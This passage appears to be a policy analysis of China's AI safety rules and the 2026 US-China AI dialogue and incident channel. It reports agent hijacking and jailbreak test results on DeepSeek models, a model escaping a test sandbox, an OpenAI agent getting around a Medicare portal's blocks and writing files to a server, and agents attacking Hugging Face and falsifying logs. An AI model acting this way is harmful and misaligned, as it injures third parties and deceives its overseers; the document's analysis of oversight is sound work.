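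At a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also repeated the old formula that AI should be safe (or secure), reliable and controllable. His remarks put no legal duty on companies. The most interesting thing about the session may be that Zheng Nanning, a senior AI scientist, briefed it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference reports that in July he warned of losing control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. His April briefing may not have covered this danger, but the leaders had chosen an adviser who took it seriously.

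At the same conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang called for weighing AI's development against its security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). The organisers released a non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI found the plan's safety proposals detailed but could not tell how anyone would carry them out. That October, the legislature added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause is binding, but Concordia AI reads it as creating no new legal requirements for AI.

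The 2026 texts deal mostly with AI agents. In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents and says users should keep the final decision. It tells developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The article presents these as requirements, but it is hard to see how a company could violate a duty to "improve" that sets no level to reach. In the same month TC260 released guidelines on AI ethics and safety, which World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a reference document.

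The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, thinks would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 had already published a 90-page study of agents that identified 11 threats. Most are everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the study's proposals to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene show some concern about loss of control. If the standard follows the study, it will deal mainly with everyday problems.

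In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, describes his call in that speech to forestall loss of control as his first known use of the idea about AI specifically, but also includes some doubt about what he meant. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned more concretely of frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen fears a rival's weapon rather than AI as such, and a government can act on that fear by building better models of its own.

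### A safety body without testers

In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during an AI summit in Paris. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety. That name describes the organisation more accurately, because it is a network of existing institutions rather than an agency with its own testers.

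CnAISDA gave Chinese scientists a place to raise severe risks. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse biological and chemical materials. Its diplomatic role is less secure, since in September 2025 Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China had proposed that summer, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's 2026 framework names the new organisation as a platform for cooperation on safety. An American official seeking a Chinese testing partner would therefore do better to approach the institutes that run tests than CnAISDA.

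### What companies promised and what they publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data, be more open about risks and study the safety of frontier models. These promises resemble those that 16 developers, including China's Zhipu, had made at an AI summit in Seoul seven months earlier. But the Seoul signatories had also agreed to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The December commitments left out both of these promises, which were the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

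*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, lists 12 developers that have published a frontier AI safety policy. The list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China, not even Zhipu. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers, likewise names a safety framework for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (Zhipu's new name).

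Chinese developers usually publish a technical report with a new model, mostly about its performance. DeepSeek did include a safety evaluation in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published in September 2025. By then people had been downloading the model for eight months, so the evaluation could not affect the release.

There were signs of change in 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of the model's hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, posts listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. The delay is the most informative of these signs, because open-weight developers attract users by releasing weights quickly. But Z.ai did release the weights, and it had advertised the same hacking skills as an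 advantage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and says that Chinese laboratories were making their open models better at cyber tasks while some American laboratories slowed releases.

### The American test of DeepSeek

The US government's CAISI ran the best-known safety test of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. The results therefore apply to the models that anyone can download.

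Hijacking an agent means hiding instructions in material it reads for its user. For example, an agent asked to summarise someone's email might find a message telling it to send the user's password to a stranger. A safe agent would summarise that message without obeying it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

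CAISI also made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's training to refuse. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them and the American models with 8 per cent.

An 8 per cent success rate is less reassuring than it looks because a user can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that firmly refuses a request once will often refuse it again. A company that runs its own model can notice ten such attempts and close the account, but DeepSeek can do that only on its own service.

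CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The comparison may also have been somewhat unequal. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, so CAISI presumably reached them through their developers' systems, where extra filters could block some requests. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so other laboratories can repeat its half of the test, and filters alone seem unlikely to explain a gap between 94 and 8 per cent. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. NIST's summary does not list its score separately or describe it as an exception, which suggests that a developer can train an open model to refuse more requests than DeepSeek's did.

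The test measured how well DeepSeek's models were protected against misuse by people. It did not show whether the models would try to escape control, and it predates the leading Chinese models of 2026.

### Chinese tests, and the comparisons of 2026

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. This is close to what the Seoul signatories promised, but the framework comes from a laboratory and a consultancy, and companies don't have to follow it.

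The laboratory then used the framework to assess a range of recent models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-copying. No model crossed a red line, and none reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-copying. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. The finding on cyberattacks is badly out of date now that GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working attacks.

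State-backed institutions now also test for severe AI risks. On 10 February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The benchmark shows that CAICT considers these risks worth measuring, and regulators could use it later, but it does not yet stop a model from going on sale. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

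Concordia AI's monitoring platform is the closest thing to an ongoing independent comparison. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though the new version could account for some of the increase. As a safety consultancy, Concordia AI has a professional interest in the subject, but it sells no models and has less reason than CAISI to favour one country.

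In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which the UK's AISI was testing it, according to The Straits Times. A sandbox is a sealed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped from one the month before, so the problem is not unique to Chinese models, though it is harder to correct in an open-weight model.

TC260 acknowledges this problem in its 2026 framework, but it also criticises closed models because outsiders can't inspect or adjust their safety rules. When Hugging Face staff investigated the July intrusion, for example, they used the open GLM-5.2 because restricted American models proved less useful. But according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. It is hard to design a model that helps defenders without also helping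 attackers, since much of the knowledge needed to trace an intrusion is also useful for carrying one out.

### Do the words reflect a change of priorities?

A sceptic can explain most of this without assuming that China's priorities have changed. The frameworks require very little of the government and nothing of companies. Meanwhile, the AI Plus plan of August 2025 pushes every part of the economy to adopt AI, with targets of over 70 per cent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. (Alvin Graylin, an American technology executive who studies Chinese AI, gives later dates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.) Local officials can report progress towards these targets, but preventing a disaster does little for their careers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents the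 sceptical view that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still care more about content than about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

Beijing's response to American warnings also supports the sceptics. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when the heads of several American developers called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". A day later, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026). The two positions are compatible, but together they mean that Beijing supports AI safety in general while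 rejecting the one proposal that would have slowed development.

The sceptical reading does not explain the detail of this work well, however. A government that only wanted to sound responsible could have repeated the 2024 sentence every year. Instead, TC260 collected incidents, identified weaknesses in the open models that China promotes, and wrote an appendix on managing agents. State-backed testers developed ways to measure dangers without any foreign request to do so. AI Plus may even increase the government's concern, because a state that puts agents into power grids, hospitals and government offices has more to lose when they misbehave. The Party, which tolerates no rival centre of power, also has its own reasons to dislike software that ignores instructions.

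Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, but that the technical work might be giving substance to its attention to risk, which had been mostly symbolic. The evidence from 2026 fits that judgement well. China takes severe risks more seriously than it did in 2023, but has not yet let this interfere much with its other goals. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in how they frame and rank them. That is probably right, but it doesn't tell us how much the experts can persuade their governments to give up.

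Stronger evidence would have to come from an action that involves a real sacrifice, and the obvious place to look is the mandatory standard for agents. If the final text sets a pass mark for cyberattacks or resistance to shutdown, and the CAC holds back a popular product that fails, the sceptical reading will be hard to maintain. If the standard requires companies to "strengthen" their controls and every product passes, the sceptical reading will look much more plausible. The final text matters more than the draft, because companies and ministries persuaded the CAC to drop its most demanding rules in 2023. Rules covering models that companies use only internally would be even stronger evidence, since the Interim Measures exempt these models and a dangerous one can do damage before anyone sells it.

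Another sign that China takes severe risks seriously would be requiring developers to withhold the weights of models above some level of danger, even though China would lose users and influence abroad. It introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. Regular delays like Z.ai's, long enough for software makers to fix their flaws before the weights are released, would also be evidence. A single delay may only show that one company was worried about its reputation.

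American companies do better on this standard in only some respects. The leading ones publish their safety policies, and several have slowed releases for security reasons, to their own disadvantage. But they can rewrite those policies, and the government tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 are voluntary. Graylin says that within days of the order the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline. That would be exactly the kind of expensive restraint still missing from the Chinese record, but also an improvised decision about one product. Chinese officials could not tell from any American law whether Washington would stop the next dangerous model.

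## The Trump-Xi summits of 2026 and the new dialogue

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, American and Chinese officials seem to have gone two years without another round of talks on AI. The Trump administration showed little interest in such talks for most of that time. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In February 2025 his vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States declined to. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI rules. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, but the main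 result was a trade truce.

The subject probably came up again because the newest models were more capable. Two American models showed a big jump in cyber skills in April 2026, a month before Trump visited Beijing. South China Morning Post (2026) linked the plan for a dialogue to both governments' concern about misuse of increasingly powerful systems.

The leaders first agreed to talk before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the summer's incidents with AI agents don't explain that agreement. They are a more likely reason the leaders added a channel for incidents in September. By then the public also knew that OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government website and interfered with several US agencies' sites, according to *Ce au convenit Trump și Xi și ce au evitat să discute* by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV.

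### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's state visit in mid-May was the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented it as a set of "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. The two leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. They also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have repeated since.

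The clearest public statement on AI came from the Chinese side a few days later, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a reporter's question at the daily briefing on 19 May. He said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. In Xinhua's report, he gave no date, agenda or participants for the dialogue.

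At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on two named bodies for trade but only promised talks on AI. Biden and Xi had made much the same promise at Woodside in 2023, and it led to a single meeting. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were also unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

### Twelve hours in New York

Senior officials prepared more this time. On 20 September, four days before the leaders met in Washington, Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. "We have now formalized something called the USA-China AI Dialogues," Bessent announced the next day, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent wanted an "incident line" for constant communication, and said the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in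 two months. The next step would be to define shared protocols for critical threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons.

Bessent's list covers most of the severe risks that American officials had tried to discuss in Geneva. But Trump did not share his concern, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably have wondered which of them to believe. Earlier in September, the heads of several American AI companies had called for limits on the pace of development, and Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to *分析：AI競賽輸不得 美中將談護欄與熱線而非放緩* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Shortly before the summit, he posted that the leaders would discuss AI at length, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

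According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators commonly suspected that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also correctly expected tighter American controls whatever happened at the summit.

Specialists who spoke to CNBC expected little more than a communication channel. According to UDN's summary, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the two countries would almost certainly not agree to slow down, but he considered a channel for national security incidents a positive step. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought they were most likely to agree on emergency communication and common definitions for the safety of advanced models. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls had not been on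 the New York agenda, but Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council expected China to press for looser controls at the summit anyway.

### Washington, 23 to 25 September

Xi's state visit ended without a joint statement. The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday, and the Chinese foreign ministry issued a list of eight points of consensus on Saturday. The passages on AI are so similar that officials from both sides must have agreed on most of the wording. The table draws on The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) for the American text, and on The Straits Times and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) for the Chinese text.

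| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

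Both governments called the November exchange the "next" one, which implies that they counted an earlier session, presumably the one in New York, as the first. They described the dialogue as established, but only agreed to establish the channel.

The purpose is vaguer than the one Bessent had described on Monday. It no longer mentions uncontrollable agents or biological weapons, and it adds "benefits" to "risks". That addition is probably more than politeness, because a dialogue about benefits gives Chinese officials a natural place to raise export controls. Hart told CNBC that China was asking the United States to accept Chinese AI models and loosen its chip restrictions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not specified what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would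 tell the other.

They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work is separate from the AI channel, though an incident involving an uncontrolled AI agent on a military network could plausibly be handled through either.

Trump accepted all of this despite refusing new guardrails. He said at the summit that he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A channel for warnings does not require either government to restrain a developer, so he could agree to it and still leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi was more cautious, saying the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development under human control, but he did not offer to slow it down either.

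### The dispute over "super intelligence"

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake". After the talks, he posted that Xi "seemed to like" his alternative, "super intelligence". The White House described this as an agreement between the two countries to adopt the term for "applicable technologies", which it did not list, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026).

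China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of this agreement, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* points out. A spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and invited all parties to "seek consensus" as the technology developed. But that invitation implies that there was no consensus yet, so this was a polite way of declining the term, and Chinese texts have continued to use "AI".

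The difference in names is mostly harmless because officials on both sides know what the other means. But it could cause trouble in a document that officials have to act on. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds people in almost every field. There has never been an "SI incident" in that sense, but any chatbot fault could count as one under Trump's usage. The officials who write rules for the channel will need a definition of "incident" that works under both names.

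### What each side wanted from November

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published the most detailed Chinese view of what should come next, citing people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* summarises its three proposals. Officials would first agree on categories and grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then set rules for reporting incidents. The third proposal was for the discussion to be part of wider US-China exchanges, with full Chinese participation and more countries heard.

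The first two proposals are close to what Bessent had asked for in New York. By American accounts, the Chinese delegation in Geneva had treated loss of control as almost theoretical, but Yuyuan Tantian's sources now wanted both governments to learn immediately when a model escaped. Anonymous accounts make it easy to float ideas without committing to them, and they are weaker evidence than a ministry's statement. But Chinese state media seldom publish such specific negotiating aims without permission.

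The United States had not published an agenda by then. Bessent outlined one on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the Shenzhen summit to "advance" the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, indicates that they were still setting up the channel, and quotes him from the same speech as saying that they had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue".

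Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump could approve discussions more easily because he was confident that the United States was ahead, though Chan still considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely". If Chan is right about Trump, American support for the dialogue may depend on the United States keeping its lead. By some measures, Chinese models are only about half a year behind.

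### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, with Bessent and Rubio beside Trump, then had an unplanned lunch. They agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). In its readout, China also promised more cooperation on AI.

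On AI, Xinhua reported that Xi had called for closer communication and coordination to keep the technology under human control. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes him as wanting to guard against its "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) uses "security risks". *Anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, was still being translated both ways at the two governments' third summit of the year.

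The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement between the two leaders on military AI. People would always be "involved" when AI made "any military decisions", he said, and AI would not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's account does not mention the agreement.

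These versions would have very different effects. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval, because a person would react too slowly. A rule that humans must take part in "any" military decision would force navies to change how they use those guns, while a rule covering only "major" operations probably would not. Bessent's last version also permits a commander to launch 500 drones that choose their own targets, because a human was involved in launching the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

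No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments had opportunities to publish it. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration on nuclear risks on the day of the summit, and the White House released a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), the following morning.

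Bessent was in the room, so his account is good evidence that the leaders discussed the subject and that the American side thought they agreed. However, he was presenting the results of a trip that had produced little else. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Xi had already said nearly the same thing about AI in general, in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September.

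The understanding would go much further than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, but it has a weaker basis. The table's source for the Lima understanding is Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | "Major military actions", or "any military decisions" |
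| Human role | "Control" | "Involved" |
| American source | Written White House statement | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary that echoes the nuclear point | Xi's general remark on human control |
| Means of checking | None | None |

"Involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds is involved in the decision but does not control it.

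The incentives differ too. Neither country gained anything by handing nuclear decisions to a machine, so the Lima statement required them to give up almost nothing. In conventional war, the side that lets its software act without waiting for people may be faster, and each side has a reason to do so whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not change those incentives. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that on 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Neither effort necessarily breaks Bessent's rule, since a human can remain involved in an operation that is mostly automatic.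 But with both militaries trying to act faster, an unwritten understanding with undefined terms is unlikely to restrain either.

### Guardrails after all?

Trump sounded more willing to accept limits after Shenzhen, though not consistently. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but conceded that it had "some bad elements". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". According to Frudd, he announced at the White House on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) gives a more cautious account of the same press conference, in which Trump said only that the two countries could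 work together on safeguards.

He did not specify a guardrail in either report. He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" and signalled that he would keep the restrictions on advanced chips. The Chinese economist Cui Fan told the Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent more or less openly agreed, telling CNBC that Chinese models were "dangerous" and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

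### Has the dialogue met?

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public report that the AI dialogue met separately that month, so it is unknown whether a meeting took place or who led it. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working.

The leaders' meeting may have been the promised exchange. The South Korean news agency Yonhap interpreted the reference to November that way in a report carried by The Korea Times in September, and this reading fits Bessent's plan to reconvene in Shenzhen. But the two presidents met for an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, so they cannot have had much time for risk levels or testing methods. Officials may have met quietly around the summit, or the session may have been due later, since Știrile ProTV reports that Beijing had scheduled it for the end of November.

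By comparison, the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The Chinese commerce ministry announced it six days later and said that the board's agricultural working group would soon meet for the first time (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Governments that publicise a trade meeting held by video would probably have mentioned a first full session on AI, unless they had agreed to keep it private. The board also had a four-month head start over the AI dialogue, since the leaders chartered it in May.

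The published passages on AI do not name anyone to lead the dialogue. Bessent and He are the obvious choices after their session in New York, and Sheehan had recommended He as the Chinese counterpart. Neither government has publicly assigned technical agencies, such as the CAC and CAISI, to a working group. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that the mismatch of expertise in Geneva could happen again. With two economic officials in charge, the more likely problem is that both delegations would be well versed in tariffs but lack expertise in testing models.

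Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Before then, their officials will have to deal with several matters more urgent than the AI dialogue. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires in late November, and its commerce ministry has threatened to retaliate for the chip rule of 16 November. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to prevent further export controls (The Straits Times). If those negotiations fail, Beijing could easily suspend the AI dialogue, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in 2024.

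## What an incident channel and exchanges on testing would require

For the incident channel to work, a developer must first detect an incident and report it to its own government. Officials must then judge whether it is serious enough to pass on, a named office must alert the other country, and someone there must answer. Most of these steps happen inside one country, so diplomats can agree on a channel and still have no warnings to send through it.

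### The Medicare intrusion

A recent Australian case shows that warnings can be slow to arrive, even between allies. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines tried a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. It opened non-public files as well as public ones, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* adds that the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

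OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation and that the agent had reached only aggregate statistics and file names. Australian officials found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The later dates below come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

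| Date in 2026 | Days since the intrusion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent gets around the portal's blocks |
| August | 44 to 74 | OpenAI discovers the intrusion |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails the public mailbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 15 September | 89 | Services Australia tells the national cyber security centre |
| 19–20 September | 93 to 94 | The prime minister's office learns of it |
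| 23 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

Detection was the slowest step. OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice what its agent had done, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australians. It noticed only because it had begun a wider review of its agents' activity, partly in response to the July attack on Hugging Face. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show his own officials in Canberra were also slow.

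In these accounts, OpenAI wrote directly to the agency it had harmed, and the US government played no part in the warning. A government channel could have replaced the email to a public mailbox and shortened the 13 days that followed, but not the weeks before OpenAI knew about the harm, because nobody had anything to report yet.

Those weeks would be much more dangerous if the portal were Chinese. If a ministry in Beijing found the intrusion by itself in July, its logs would show a computer in the United States getting past access controls and writing files to a government server, which would look like espionage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

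### Who has to report

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has parts of such a system. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, has agreements to evaluate new models from the leading laboratories, so its staff know whom to ask there. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office, usually within 15 days. But the state's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified. Companies can also tell each other about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it has no role in mandatory reporting.

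The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This is sensible, because a company that expects punishment will consult its lawyers before reporting an incident.

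China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators only hours to report serious incidents. But the rules deal mainly with damage to an operator's own network and may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network. The Interim Measures exempt systems that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's agent was running in an internal evaluation. TC260's guideline on AI emergencies is voluntary.

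### If the agent had been Chinese

A Chinese developer would not have noticed the intrusion any more easily. Once it did, its report might well have reached Beijing faster than an American company's would reach Washington, because the CAC decides whether the developer's products can launch, which gives the developer a strong reason to keep the regulator informed.

The warning would probably have slowed after that. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* lists centralised decision-making and a reluctance to pass bad news upwards among the weaknesses of China's crisis management. An official who learned of a minor intrusion in Australia would have had little to gain by raising it with the leadership, and no authority to tell Canberra without doing so. A Chinese company that emailed a foreign government on its own, as OpenAI did, would have taken a considerable political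 risk. So a Chinese incident might have been reported sooner at home, but foreign governments might have been told later or not at all.

Incidents involving open-weight models would be harder to detect and trace. OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing its own agents' activity. Z.ai has no such records for a copy of GLM-5.3 that a stranger has downloaded and runs on a rented server in a third country, and OpenAI has none for copies of its open model, gpt-oss. In these cases, only the victim or the company renting out the server can detect the incident. If either government then used the channel to ask whether the other side was responsible, the other might have to reply that nobody knows.

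### What counts as an incident

The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of any threshold. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part and falsified logs to hide their actions. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been public for four days, so Washington could have told Beijing little new except who was probably responsible.

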